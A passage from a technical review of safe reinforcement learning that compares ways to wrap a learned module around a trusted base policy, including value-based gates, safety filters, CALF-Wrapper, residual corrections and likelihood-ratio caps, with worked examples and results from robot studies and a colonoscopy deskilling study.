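The gate compares the critic's estimates for the module's action and the base's action, so only the error in the difference between them affects its choice. If the critic overestimates both actions in a state by 5, the gate makes the same choice as it would with perfect estimates. Scoring both actions with one critic is therefore safer than you would expect from the error in each estimate, at least where the two actions are similar.

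*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) applies the same comparison to danger instead of reward. Its wrapper blocks a learned action when its estimated danger exceeds that of a trusted backup policy by more than a threshold. This threshold is a tolerance, so actions slightly more dangerous than the backup's get through, and the small losses of safety add up over the task. An absolute limit on danger could instead block actions that are safer than the backup's. If the backup has a 30% chance of crashing from the current state, a rule against any action with a risk above 20% could block an action that lowers the risk to 25%.

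### Why the critic should estimate the base's values

The proof uses Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then following the base. Most critics in reinforcement learning don't estimate this return, because they learn from the combined system while the module is improving.

Suppose a robot can carry a part along a slow route, which the base handles well, for an undiscounted return of 1. It can also take a shortcut through a narrow passage, where the base always gets stuck and earns 0, while the module gets through and earns 2. A critic that evaluates the combined system gives the shortcut a value of 2, so the gate opens and the robot enters the passage. If a later training update makes the module worse in the passage, or the gate closes there by mistake, the robot earns 0 where the base would have earned 1. A critic that evaluates the base gives the shortcut a value of 0,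 so the robot stays on the slow route.

That choice is safe, but the robot never gets the return of 2, even if the module handles the passage perfectly. A gate with a base critic misses any gain that requires several module actions in a row when the first looks bad on its own. This loss adds to the one from the margin, and a more accurate critic would not reduce it.

A proof can also use a critic that estimates the values of the gated system. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* states the lemma in a form that uses the new policy's action values and averages over the states that the old policy visits. If the critic's estimates are accurate to within ε, the same arithmetic gives the same limit on the loss. But the gated system's actions depend on both the critic and the module, so updating either one can change the values that the critic has to estimate. The base's values don't change,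 so engineers can estimate them once and then freeze the critic.

Nadjahi and colleagues faced a similar choice when learning from recorded data. One of their theorems covers a single round of improvement, which uses the base's action values, but not further rounds, which use the values of each successive policy. In tests on random problems with 50 states and four actions, the single-round version was no safer than the version with further rounds, and it performed worse when the datasets were large.

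Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, use one frozen critic and one that keeps learning. Their base is a robot policy trained to imitate human demonstrations. They run the base for a few episodes, build the first critic by estimating the base's action values from the returns and from how likely it is to choose each action, and then freeze that critic. The second critic starts as a copy and is updated as the module trains. At each step, the robot takes the base's action if the frozen critic's estimate for it is higher than the second critic's estimate for the module's action, and otherwise takes the module's action.

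This design would accept the shortcut because it compares 1 for the slow route with 2 for the passage. It can therefore make gains that a pure base critic would miss. However, the proof for a base critic no longer applies, and errors in two separately trained critics may not cancel. Dodeja and colleagues report that success rates rose from 50–60% for the base to 80–100% in most of the simulated environments.

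### Unfamiliar states and favourable errors

The sum in the lemma runs over the states that the combined system visits. A critic trained on recordings of the base may be accurate in the states those recordings cover but badly wrong in new states that the module leads to. Kakade and Langford describe a related "measure mismatch" between the states that the current policy visits and those that an optimal policy would visit. *Muesli* (2021) similarly warns that performance can fall if a new policy spends more time in a state where it has had no training.

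A margin chosen from errors in familiar states gives little protection in unfamiliar ones. Suppose the critic's error is at most 0.02 in states the base visits and 0.5 in all others, and the combined system spends a tenth of its discounted time in the unfamiliar states. With τ = 0.04, familiar states contribute no loss. Unfamiliar ones can lose 2 × 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.96 per step, so the total loss can reach 0.1 × 0.96/0.05 = 1.92, more than twice the 0.8 possible with an accurate critic and no margin.

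Training can also steer the module towards the critic's mistakes. Many methods train the module to choose actions with high estimates, but an estimate can be high because the action is good or because the critic overestimates it. Suppose the module picks the highest-scoring of 100 actions that are all exactly as good as the base's. If the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the winning estimate is about 0.05 too high on average, enough to pass a margin of 0.04. The theorem still holds, because its ε is the largest error and 0.02 is a typical one. Engineers introduce the same bias when they train several critics and keep the one that shows the largest benefit from the module.

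A direct check is to take the module's action once, let the base finish the task, and compare the average return over many such runs with the critic's estimate. This tests the value the proof uses, on the actions the module prefers, but it requires many extra runs from similar states, which may be hard to collect on a physical robot. Another approach, described in a later section, uses recorded data to learn when the module should abstain. The guarantee for the wrapper by Malaniya and colleagues holds even when the critic is inaccurate, but only because it concerns reaching a goal and not the return.

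### FIND: a value comparison on a physical robot

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, used a gate of this kind on a robot arm that practises by itself. Their system, FIND, uses π0.5 as its base. π0.5 is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations for each of eight tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and hanging a mug, and then froze it. The module adds a correction of limited size to the base's action, and this correction starts at zero.

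At every step, the critic estimates the value of the base's action with and without the correction. The critic is an ensemble of ten estimators, and the gate uses their average. The robot executes the corrected action only if its estimated value exceeds that of the base's action by more than a threshold δ, which plays the role of τ. Fang and colleagues do not report the value of δ.

During practice, a separate vision-language model chooses a task that is possible in the current scene, favouring tasks with low recent success. It then compares images from before and after the attempt to judge whether the robot succeeded. The critic learns from this verdict as its reward, so wrong verdicts would distort the gate as well as the module. The vision-language model used, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged all 100 test pairs correctly.

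The success rate across the eight tasks, as judged by human assessors, rose from 55% for the base to 71.9% at the end of training. The final figure is an average over five training runs, with 20 attempts per task in each. One six-hour run included 456 practice episodes, and people had to rearrange the scene in 30 of them.

Fang and colleagues also trained a version without the gate, which improved substantially less. They show this only as a curve and give no final success rate, so the size of the gate's contribution is unclear. The gate also affects which experiences the robot collects, so without it the module may have learned from worse data. Alternatively, bad corrections may have spoiled attempts the base would have completed. Switching off the gate only after training would help separate these explanations.

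The design lacks most of what the proof requires. The critic learns from both demonstrations and the combined system's own experience, its error has no known bound, and the same average of ten estimates both trains the module and opens the gate. Fang and colleagues say the gate prevents unreliable corrections from degrading the base, and the ablation supports that in practice. They don't report how often the gate opened or how many attempts went worse than they would have with the base alone.

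The direction of the comparison can determine which policy acts when a calculation fails. A failed calculation can return "not a number", and on a computer any comparison with that value is false. In FIND the module acts only if the comparison is true, so the base acts when an estimate fails. The rule that Dodeja and colleagues print would let the module act on a failed estimate unless the code checks for it. *CereVLA* (2026), which also evaluates corrections to a frozen robot model before using them, explicitly checks whether the computed output is finite and uses the uncorrected action if it is not.

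### ReCoVLA: opening the gate only after a failure

A gate can also open only when something has visibly gone wrong, without comparing values. *ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a fine-tuned π0.5 frozen. It collects the base's failures in simulation, such as a dropped can or a vegetable in the wrong bowl, and trains a separate correction policy for each type. On the physical robot, a vision-language model receives five camera images taken 15 seconds apart. If it recognizes a known failure with enough confidence, the wrapper adds the matching correction to the base's action. For an unknown failure, the base acts alone.

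In simulation, success on three tasks rose from 36.7% to 66.7%. On the physical robot, it rose from 16 to 37 out of 60 attempts. These gains are larger than FIND's, but the robots, tasks and starting success rates differ, so the figures don't show which gate is better.

The quality of the corrections mattered as well. Hu and colleagues also tested a correction policy trained on rewards for the whole task instead of a particular failure. On the physical robot, it succeeded in 16 of 60 attempts, the same as the base. It sorted vegetables successfully in only two of 20 attempts, compared with five for the base, but had three more successes than the base across the other two tasks. With so few attempts, these differences could be due to chance.

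For a gate that opens on failure, the main risk is a false alarm. Hu and colleagues report that their detector correctly identified the type of failure in 84.6% of 117 cases. All the cases were failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often the detector would interrupt a robot that was doing well. Even a correct detection can lead to harm if the base would have recovered by itself, for example by picking up a can it had dropped.

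In the running example, the module rescues 15 of the base's 30 failures and spoils 5 of its 70 successes. A detector that recognized every failure in time and raised no false alarms would match the perfect gate, with 85 successes. A less accurate detector might catch 80% of the failures and wrongly open the gate in 10% of the cases that the base would have completed. If these errors are unrelated to whether the module helps, the system gets 12 rescues and an average of 0.5 losses, for 81.5 successes and a harm rate of 0.5%. Leaving the module on all the time gives 80 successes and a harm rate of 5%.

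*VLA-Corrector* (2026) uses a similar gate but no trained correction. When its risk check raises an alarm, the wrapper discards the planned movements and gives the same frozen model a recovery instruction. Otherwise, the original task continues unchanged.

Neither design can improve an attempt that is going normally, for example by finishing it faster. A gate that compares values can act at any step, so it can speed up these attempts if the reward includes speed, but it then depends on the critic throughout the task.

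## Returning to the base in the middle of a task

When a wrapper switches the module off partway through a task, the base has to start from whatever state the module has left the system in. The base might never have entered that state by itself and may be unable to leave it safely.

### A handover that comes too late

Suppose a delivery vehicle has to stop in front of a barrier. The base drives at 10 m/s and the module at 20 m/s, and full braking slows the vehicle by 5 m/s every second. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, which is 10 m at the base's speed and 40 m at the module's. If the wrapper hands control back to the base with 30 m left, the base brakes as hard as it can, but the vehicle still hits the barrier at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s. If the base had been driving all along, the vehicle could have stopped from the same point with 20 m to spare.

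Exact recovery still holds here, since the base alone chooses every action from the handover on. The search model by Tonmoy and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because each search starts from scratch.

A state is *recoverable* if the base can still avoid failure from it. In this example, the state consists of the speed v and the distance d to the barrier, and it is recoverable if v² ≤ 10d. At 20 m/s the base needs at least 40 m to avoid the barrier, so the handover came half a second too late.

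### Backup, certified set and monitor

Control engineers deal with this by working out in advance how the system will recover. They first choose a backup controller simple enough to verify. It can be the base itself or something simpler, such as a rule that brakes the vehicle to a stop.

They then find a set of states from which the backup provably avoids failure. Every state in the set must have an action that keeps the system in the set, whatever disturbances occur. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set controlled-invariant.

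Finally, a monitor checks each action the module proposes and intervenes if the action could take the system out of the set. It has to check the next state as well as the current one. If the wrapper decides every 0.1 seconds, a vehicle at 20 m/s covers 2 m between decisions. At 41 m from the barrier the vehicle is still recoverable, but one more step at the same speed would leave it with 39 m when it needs 40 m, so the monitor has to intervene at 41 m.

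If the system starts inside the set, every permitted action keeps it there, so the backup can always take over. This argument works for any module, however bad. But it depends on an accurate model of the vehicle, so worn brakes would invalidate it.

Designs differ in what they do when an action fails the check. As Malaniya and colleagues describe, the Simplex architecture switches to the backup controller, a *shield* rejects or replaces the offending action, and a *predictive safety filter* uses a model of the system to find a modified action that satisfies the constraints. At 41 m, a Simplex wrapper would hand control to the backup, which might brake fully until the vehicle stops. A shield could brake fully for one step and then check the module's next proposal. A predictive filter could brake at 2.5 m/s², half the available force, if that is enough to keep the vehicle recoverable for another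 step.

Avoiding failure is a weaker guarantee than matching the base. A backup that stops the vehicle in the road prevents a crash, but a parcel the base would have delivered on time arrives late or not at all. To preserve the base's performance, the set must contain only states from which the base can still finish the task.

Repeated interventions can also make the system oscillate. Oh and colleagues cite studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the system switched back and forth between the policy and the filter. The vehicle would then alternately accelerate and brake all the way to the barrier.

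### How a small certified set reduces the gain

Engineers can usually certify only part of the set of recoverable states, so the monitor switches to the base earlier than it needs to. Suppose the vehicle enters a 400 m road to the barrier at its cruising speed. The base alone takes 41 seconds. The module drives at 20 m/s until the monitor hands control to the base, which slows to 10 m/s and finishes as usual. If the handover happens D metres from the barrier, the journey takes 20 + D/20 seconds.

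| Shortest certified distance for a handover at 20 m/s | Journey time | Time saved compared with the base |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 22 s | 19 s |
| 80 m | 24 s | 17 s |
| 200 m | 30 s | 11 s |

The vehicle stops safely in all three cases, but every extra 20 m of safety margin reduces the gain by one second. If the certificate doesn't cover a speed of 20 m/s, the module can never drive at that speed, and most or all of the gain disappears. Uncertainty about the system also reduces the gain. For example, if engineers can count on only 2.5 m/s² of braking on a wet road, the stopping distance doubles to 80 m.

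### CALF-Wrapper

Malaniya and colleagues' CALF-Wrapper does not need a certified set or a model of the environment to return to the base. They call the learned module the "base policy" and the trusted base the "fallback policy".

The wrapper uses a critic that estimates the module's return from the current state. It stores a record value, v†, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step it applies the following rule:

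1. If the system is already in the goal region, the base acts.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate is at least v† + ν, the module acts and the estimate becomes the new record. The threshold ν (nu) is a fixed positive number.
3. Otherwise, the module acts with probability ρ_t, and the base acts the rest of the time.

CALF-Wrapper compares the current state with the best one so far and lets the module continue if the current state is better. The critic margin in the previous section instead compares two actions in the same state.

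The acceptance probability decays as ρ_t = p·λ^t, where p is at most 1 and λ is less than 1. With p = 1 and λ = 0.95, the module is certain to act at the first step. Its chance of random acceptance falls to about 60% after ten steps and about 8% after fifty. Over an endless run, the expected number of random acceptances is at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

The wrapper inherits the base's guarantee of eventually reaching the goal because the module acts only a finite number of times. Each time the critic opens the gate, the record rises by at least ν. The record can't exceed the upper limit on the critic's estimates, so these openings must stop. With probability 1, the random acceptances also stop, because their probabilities have a finite sum. After the module's last action, the base controls the system and takes it to the goal.

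The theorem makes the strong assumption that the base can reach the goal from every state, including any state in which the module might leave the system. The vehicle at 20 m/s with 30 m left can't stop in time, so its base wouldn't qualify. Even a rare permanent crash would disqualify a base, because it can't reach the goal afterward. Malaniya and colleagues say that the wrapper doesn't detect or prevent constraint violations, and that their results don't establish collision avoidance.

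"Eventually" can also mean a long time. In the pendulum task, the critic's upper limit is 0 and ν is about 0.0155. If the first estimate were −300, the record could rise about 19,000 times before reaching the limit, but an episode lasts only 200 steps. The experiments don't use the separate bounds on arrival time, which require, among other conditions, a base that approaches the goal at a known rate.

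### What happened to the return

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper in four simulated tasks. It had to bring a pendulum upright, swing up a pole on a moving cart, steer an underwater vehicle around a contaminated zone to an opening at the surface, and drive a robot to a goal with the option of catching a moving treasure on the way. From each training run they took one weak, one intermediate and one strong version of the module, each with the critic from the same point in training.

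They combined each version with six settings of the acceptance probability. The "Conservative" setting has no random acceptance, so the module acts only when the critic's estimate exceeds its previous best. "Guarded" is meant to give the module at least 10% of the steps on average, and "Almost Open" at least 95%. They compared each version of the module with the base on four tasks under all six settings, for 24 comparisons per version. Each comparison used 100 trials from the same starting conditions.

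| Version of the module | Return significantly higher than the base's | Significantly lower | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| Intermediate | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Strong | 23 | 0 | 1 |

The underwater vehicle is the clearest example of reaching the goal without preserving the base's return. With the weak module and the Guarded setting, it reached the goal in all 100 trials, but its average return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the base alone. This happened even though the base supplied 83% of the actions. With the Conservative setting, the vehicle also reached the goal in every trial, and its average return was −1,148.

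With the strong module, the Guarded setting scored −498 on the same task, better than the base and slightly better than the module alone (−539). Across the four tasks, nine of the 24 combinations with strong modules did significantly better than both of their components. An owner who knows that the module is good could therefore gain a lot from this wrapper. The theorem applies equally to good and bad modules, so the owner can't use it to find out which kind they have.

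Every version of the module had a 100% success rate under the Conservative and Guarded settings. Under Almost Open, the weak pendulum module reached the goal in only 2 of 100 trials. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns an endless run. At that setting, an endless run would have about 1,900 random acceptances on average, so the module still dominates when the episode ends after 200 steps.

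In a May 2025 version of the paper, Malaniya and colleagues wrote that their analysis proves the goal-reaching guarantee "while preserving or improving upon the performance of the base policy", where the base policy is the learned one. The main theorem in that version has the same form and does not cover return. The later experiments include counterexamples, such as the treasure-collecting robot, which had a significantly lower return with the strong module and the Conservative setting than with the strong module alone. The newer abstract omits the claim.

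Random errors in the critic did surprisingly little damage. Malaniya and colleagues added noise to the strong modules' critic estimates under the Conservative setting, and the success rate stayed at 100% even when the noise was 200 times the threshold ν. At that level, the underwater vehicle's return fell from −560 to −658, almost exactly the base policy's return. A likely reason is that one large random error sets a record that later estimates rarely beat, which leaves the base in control. A critic that consistently overrates bad states could do much more harm, because it would keep letting the module act in them.

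They also compared the Guarded setting with modules trained to reach the goal on their own by penalizing failure. Early in training, these modules reached the goal in 0%, 97%, 1% and 79% of trials on the four tasks. Late in training, the rates rose to 99% or 100%, but the wrapper still had a higher average return on all four tasks. The trusted base seems most useful for reaching the goal while the module is still poor.

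### A filter with no long-run cost

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not limit what a module can achieve in the long run, if the filter blocks only what is unsafe and the module trains with the filter in place. Monitors and filters have a reputation for imposing such a limit.

Their theorem starts from the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in this set. A *perfect filter* leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The module gets no information about which of its actions the filter has replaced, and the filter functions as part of its environment.

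Suppose a vehicle chooses once among three speeds. Going fast would earn 3 but is unsafe, medium earns 2, and slow earns 1. The filter replaces fast with slow. A module trained without the filter learns to choose fast, so it earns only 1 when engineers add the filter later. A module trained with the filter earns 1 for choosing fast and 2 for choosing medium, so it learns to choose medium, the best safe option. If an overcautious filter also blocked medium, the module could not earn more than 1, however it was trained.

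The general proof extends this to tasks with many steps. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter outputs when the module proposes a in state s, and s′ for the next state. The best return that a module can achieve through the filter satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

and the best return of any policy that never fails satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

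The filter's possible outputs in state s are exactly the safe actions, so both maximums cover the same options. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal. A module within ε of the best return in the filtered environment is therefore within ε of the best safe policy's return, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

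This gives a long-run guarantee about average return. If the base never fails, it is one of the safe policies, so the best safe policy earns at least as much as the base. A module that learned the best safe policy would therefore match or beat the base. Before then it might earn far less, because the theorem puts no lower limit on return during training.

The theorem also requires that the environment and the filter don't change over time, and that training always starts in a safe state. Safety here means a failure probability of exactly zero. If a gust of wind could cause a crash from every state, even with a tiny probability, the safe set would be empty and the theorem would not apply. The theorem only extends existing convergence results to the filtered environment, so a training method that gets stuck without a filter may also get stuck with one.

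### Filters that fall short of the theorem

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a wall. In the other it earned rewards for driving quickly around a circle inside a walled area. They trained five modules for each method and task.

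Both filters used the same learned backup policy. The first used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe, and switched to the backup if not. The second simulated the module's proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came to a stop. A stopped car is safe in these tasks, so such a simulation is enough to justify the action.

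The simulation-based filter had no safety violations in training on either task. The network-based filter had some, but fewer than either of two comparison methods without a filter. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the comparison methods. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter led to clearly higher returns and faster learning, possibly because the car spent less time driving into walls. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the network-based filter and kept the ones with the best return and fewest violations, so its results may somewhat overstate its performance.

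The zero violations apply only to the module's training. The backup had already trained for two million simulated steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the module. A team without a good simulator would need another way to get a backup, and crashes while training it could cancel out the benefit.

Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The network-based one approximates the largest safe set, but its errors let some unsafe actions through. The simulation-based one is safe but can be too strict, because it blocks any action after which its backup fails to stop in time, even if a better backup could. This filter also needs a safe state in which to end the simulation, and an aircraft, for example, can't stop in the air.

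Exact calculation is rarely possible. Oh and colleagues say that the standard method doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. The vehicle in front of the barrier has two dimensions, but their simulated car has 40 sensor readings in one task and 72 in the other. For most realistic systems, the available filter will therefore let through some failures, block some gains, or both.

### When the base includes people

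In many workplaces the base is a person, and switching the module off restores the equipment but may not restore the person's earlier performance. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined this at four centres in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Late in 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. After that, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

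The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without its help in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

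If the drop is real, comparing detection with the software on and off would exaggerate the software's benefit. A meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that such software raises detection by 8.1 points. If it did so here, detection would rise from 22.4% to 30.5%, only 2.1 points above the doctors' original 28.4%. On days without the software, patients would be worse off than before it was introduced.

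The evidence for a real drop is far from conclusive. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the comparison was not randomized and covered short periods in one country, and that the drop could reflect seasonal variation or a change in the patients. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, arguably the more important figure, barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

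A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between the first and last phases was not significant.

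For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result is consistent with a modest loss of skill, though probably not one as large as the Polish estimate. However, the two studies used different measures of detection. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied less on the software, since it never improved their results.

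The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. If they are right, a planned withdrawal might do little lasting harm, but a sudden failure would leave patients with doctors who had been relying on the software until that day.

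## Limiting how far the module may depart from the base

A wrapper can also restrict how much difference the module makes, without estimating when the module helps. Engineers can limit the size of the module's corrections, the share of steps at which it acts, or the factor by which it raises the probability of any action. Each limit has a setting that recovers the base policy. Loosening the limit from that setting raises both the largest possible harm and the largest possible gain.

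### Small corrections to the base's action

In residual reinforcement learning, an unrestricted correction can overrule the base completely, so many recent designs multiply it by a scale factor κ (kappa):

a = a_b + κ·a_m

The module's output a_m passes through a function that keeps every component between −1 and 1, so no component of the correction can exceed κ in magnitude. At κ = 0, the base acts alone. Even if the module's last layer starts at zero, the robot departs from the base as soon as training begins, because reinforcement learning randomly varies the actions to find out which work better.

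A small correction can still cause a large loss. Suppose the base is deterministic and the action is a single number, such as a motor's torque. Suppose also that Q(s, a), the return from taking action a once and then following the base, changes by at most L per unit of change in a. Each correction then gains or loses at most Lκ, and by the performance difference lemma the total gain or loss is at most

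Lκ/(1 − γ)

With L = 2, κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 0.4 in either direction, and halving κ halves it. In many robot tasks, L is too large for the formula to be useful. One of the experimental tasks in *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) is to insert a peg into a hole with 3 mm of clearance, so a few millimetres can separate success from failure.

Policy Decorator trains a small residual network on top of a frozen robot policy trained on demonstrations. The network starts with random weights, so its early corrections are poor. Yuan and colleagues therefore introduce them gradually. The probability of adding the correction to the base policy's action rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first H training steps; otherwise, the base acts alone.

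The simulation experiments used two kinds of base policy. The first was tested on eight tasks and the second on only six of them, because it already succeeded more than 99% of the time on the other two. When the module received exact measurements instead of camera images, success rose to nearly 100% on all the tasks. Residual learning without the scale factor and schedule improved the second base on only three of its six tasks, and did poorly with the first.

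The best scale, κ, depends on the task. Values from 0.03 to 0.1 eventually led to similar success rates for stacking cubes, as did values from 0.1 to 0.5 for pushing a chair. A κ that is too small can lower the final success rate, while one that is too large slows learning. A schedule that is too short can make training fail completely, but a long one mostly just takes more time.

Gradual exploration offers protection only during training, because the module acts at every step once the schedule ends. Even during training, the protection may be incomplete. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) also used a schedule to limit the size of the residual, and they collected their first data with the base alone. Performance still dropped when the module began to explore, then rose above that of the comparison methods.

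Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, trained a correction module on a physical robot with two hands, each with 20 controlled joints. The lead authors work for the company that makes the hands. Their base is a fine-tuned π0.5, the vision-language-action model also used in FIND. They froze it partly to keep it as an exact fallback. A separate network compresses each hand's 20 joint commands into nine numbers, and the module corrects those nine. This favours coordinated finger movements like those in the network's training recordings. For comparison, they also trained a module that corrects each joint directly.

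| Task | Base | Compressed corrections | Joint-by-joint corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a marker from one hand to the other | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| Rotate a marker within one hand | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, after about 150 practice episodes for each module. Even if all 20 attempts succeed, the true success rate could still be about 83%, though the improvement on the rotation task is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

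Zhu and colleagues say that a zero correction exactly recovers the base's command, but their wrapper then clips the compressed hand movements to a range recorded during training and limits how fast the joints can move. If the base's own output falls outside that range, the wrapper changes it even when the correction is zero. An owner who wants exact recovery would also have to bypass these limits or treat them as part of the base.

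### Errors that small corrections leave in place

Suppose a robot arm's base policy reaches for the wrong one of two cups that stand 20 cm apart. At each step, the base closes 10% of the remaining distance to its target, and the module can add a movement of at most 1 mm. If the module pushes the arm towards the correct cup, the arm comes to rest 10 mm from the wrong one, where the base pulls it back by 1 mm per step. To hold the arm at the correct cup, the module would need corrections of 20 mm per step. The same pull limits the damage from a bad module, which could drag the arm at most 10 mm from a correct target.

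Many failures remained in a robot study that used a scale factor of 0.1. In *VLaRL*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained corrections for two frozen vision-language-action models in simulation, then used them on a real robot without further training. They made 40 attempts at each of four tasks with each model, and success rose in all eight pairings of model and task. With one model, success at pressing the correct button rose from 67.5% to 100%, but success at pushing a block rose only from 22.5% to 50%. With the other model, success at stacking cups rose only from 17.5% to 45%.

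Saito and colleagues don't give a cause for each remaining failure. Some may come from differences in friction and contact between the simulator and the real robot, which a larger scale factor wouldn't fix.

Zhu and colleagues found that residual training helped little when the base succeeded in fewer than about 20% of attempts, and helped consistently above about 50%. A base that rarely succeeds gives the module few successful attempts to learn from. But 20% isn't a strict threshold, since the weaker cup-stacking base still improved. This may be because Saito and colleagues rewarded partial progress and could easily practise in simulation, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave a reward only at the end of each attempt on a real robot.

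Sometimes a small correction could prevent a failure, but training doesn't reward the module for making it. *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot that grasps a wrench, fits it onto a nut and turns it. With a separate module for each stage and a fixed reward for completing it, the robot finished the whole task in 54.5% of attempts. A loose grasp earned the same reward as a firm one, even though it made the wrench more likely to slip later. Multiplying each reward by the estimated chance that the next stage would succeed raised the completion rate to 85.6%. Success at the individual stages barely changed, and the corrections were small in both versions.

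### Letting the module act at a small share of steps

In conservative policy iteration, Kakade and Langford's mixing method, the wrapper uses the module's action with probability α at each step and the base's action otherwise. At α = 0, the system is the base. Policy Decorator's schedule is the same kind of mixture, with α rising to 1.

The mixing weight α directly limits harm. Let M be the largest absolute value of the module's average advantage in any state. The base's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so each step of the mixture gains or loses at most αM on average. By the performance difference lemma, the total gain or loss is at most αM/(1 − γ).

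Kakade and Langford go further and show when the mixture must be better than the base. Let Ā be the module's average advantage over the states that the base visits, with later states discounted. Then

return of mixture − return of base ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [ Ā − 2M·αγ/(1 − γ(1 − α)) ]

If the mixture visited the same states as the base, the gain would be αĀ/(1 − γ). But once the module has acted, the system may enter states that the base never visits, where the module's actions could be much worse. The fraction αγ/(1 − γ(1 − α)) is the discounted share of time after the module's first action. During that time, the module's average advantage could fall from as high as M in the base's states to as low as −M, which gives the factor of 2M.

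The safe weight shrinks as the horizon grows because a longer task gives the module more chances to act early and alter everything that follows. With α = 0.01, about 8% of the discounted time comes after the module's first action when γ = 0.9, and about 50% when γ = 0.99. The table shows what the bound allows for Ā = 0.1 and M = 0.5. The last column gives the gain from a module that is always on and actually averages an advantage of 0.1 in the states it reaches.

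| γ | Largest α at which the bound rules out a loss | Best guaranteed gain | Possible gain with the module always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 0.003 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.58% | 0.003 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.11% | 0.003 | 10 |

The guaranteed gain hardly changes with the horizon, while the gain the owner may be giving up grows tenfold. Kakade and Langford address this by repeating the procedure, using each mixture as the base for the next round. Many small gains can then add up, but every round needs a new, reliable estimate of Ā.

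The bound covers the worst case, in which the module is as bad as possible in every unfamiliar state. In practice a much larger weight will often be safe, but the theorem gives no way to identify those cases. Prinster and colleagues trace a large family of later methods to the same idea of controlling risk by staying close to a trusted policy. Most of these methods leave the user to tune the permitted distance.

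### A cap on the likelihood ratio

A third approach limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. Write π₀(a|x) for the probability that the base chooses action a in situation x, and π(a|x) for the new policy's probability. The wrapper enforces

π(a|x) ≤ c·π₀(a|x) for every action a

The *likelihood ratio* π/π₀ therefore cannot exceed c. At c = 1, the new policy must equal the base, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1 and no new probability can be larger than the base probability it replaces.

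Let h(x, a) be the expected harm from action a, which is zero or positive. For a single decision, the new policy's expected harm is

Σ π(a|x)·h(x, a) ≤ Σ c·π₀(a|x)·h(x, a) = c × (the base's expected harm)

The proof does not require modeling or estimating the harm. The limit holds in every situation and for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. The module also cannot introduce an action that the base never takes. The proof fails for quantities that can be negative, such as a loss with gains subtracted, because multiplying a negative term by a larger probability makes it more negative.

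The cap also limits the gain. Suppose the base's actions have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. To earn as much as possible, the new policy should give the best 1/c of these actions c times their old probability and drop the rest. The remaining rewards are spread evenly between 1 − 1/c and 1, so the best possible mean is

1 − 1/(2c)

If 0.1% of the base's actions are harmful, the trade-off is as follows.

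| Cap c | Actions that remain | Best mean reward | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | top half | 0.75 | 0.2% |
| 5 | top fifth | 0.9 | 0.5% |

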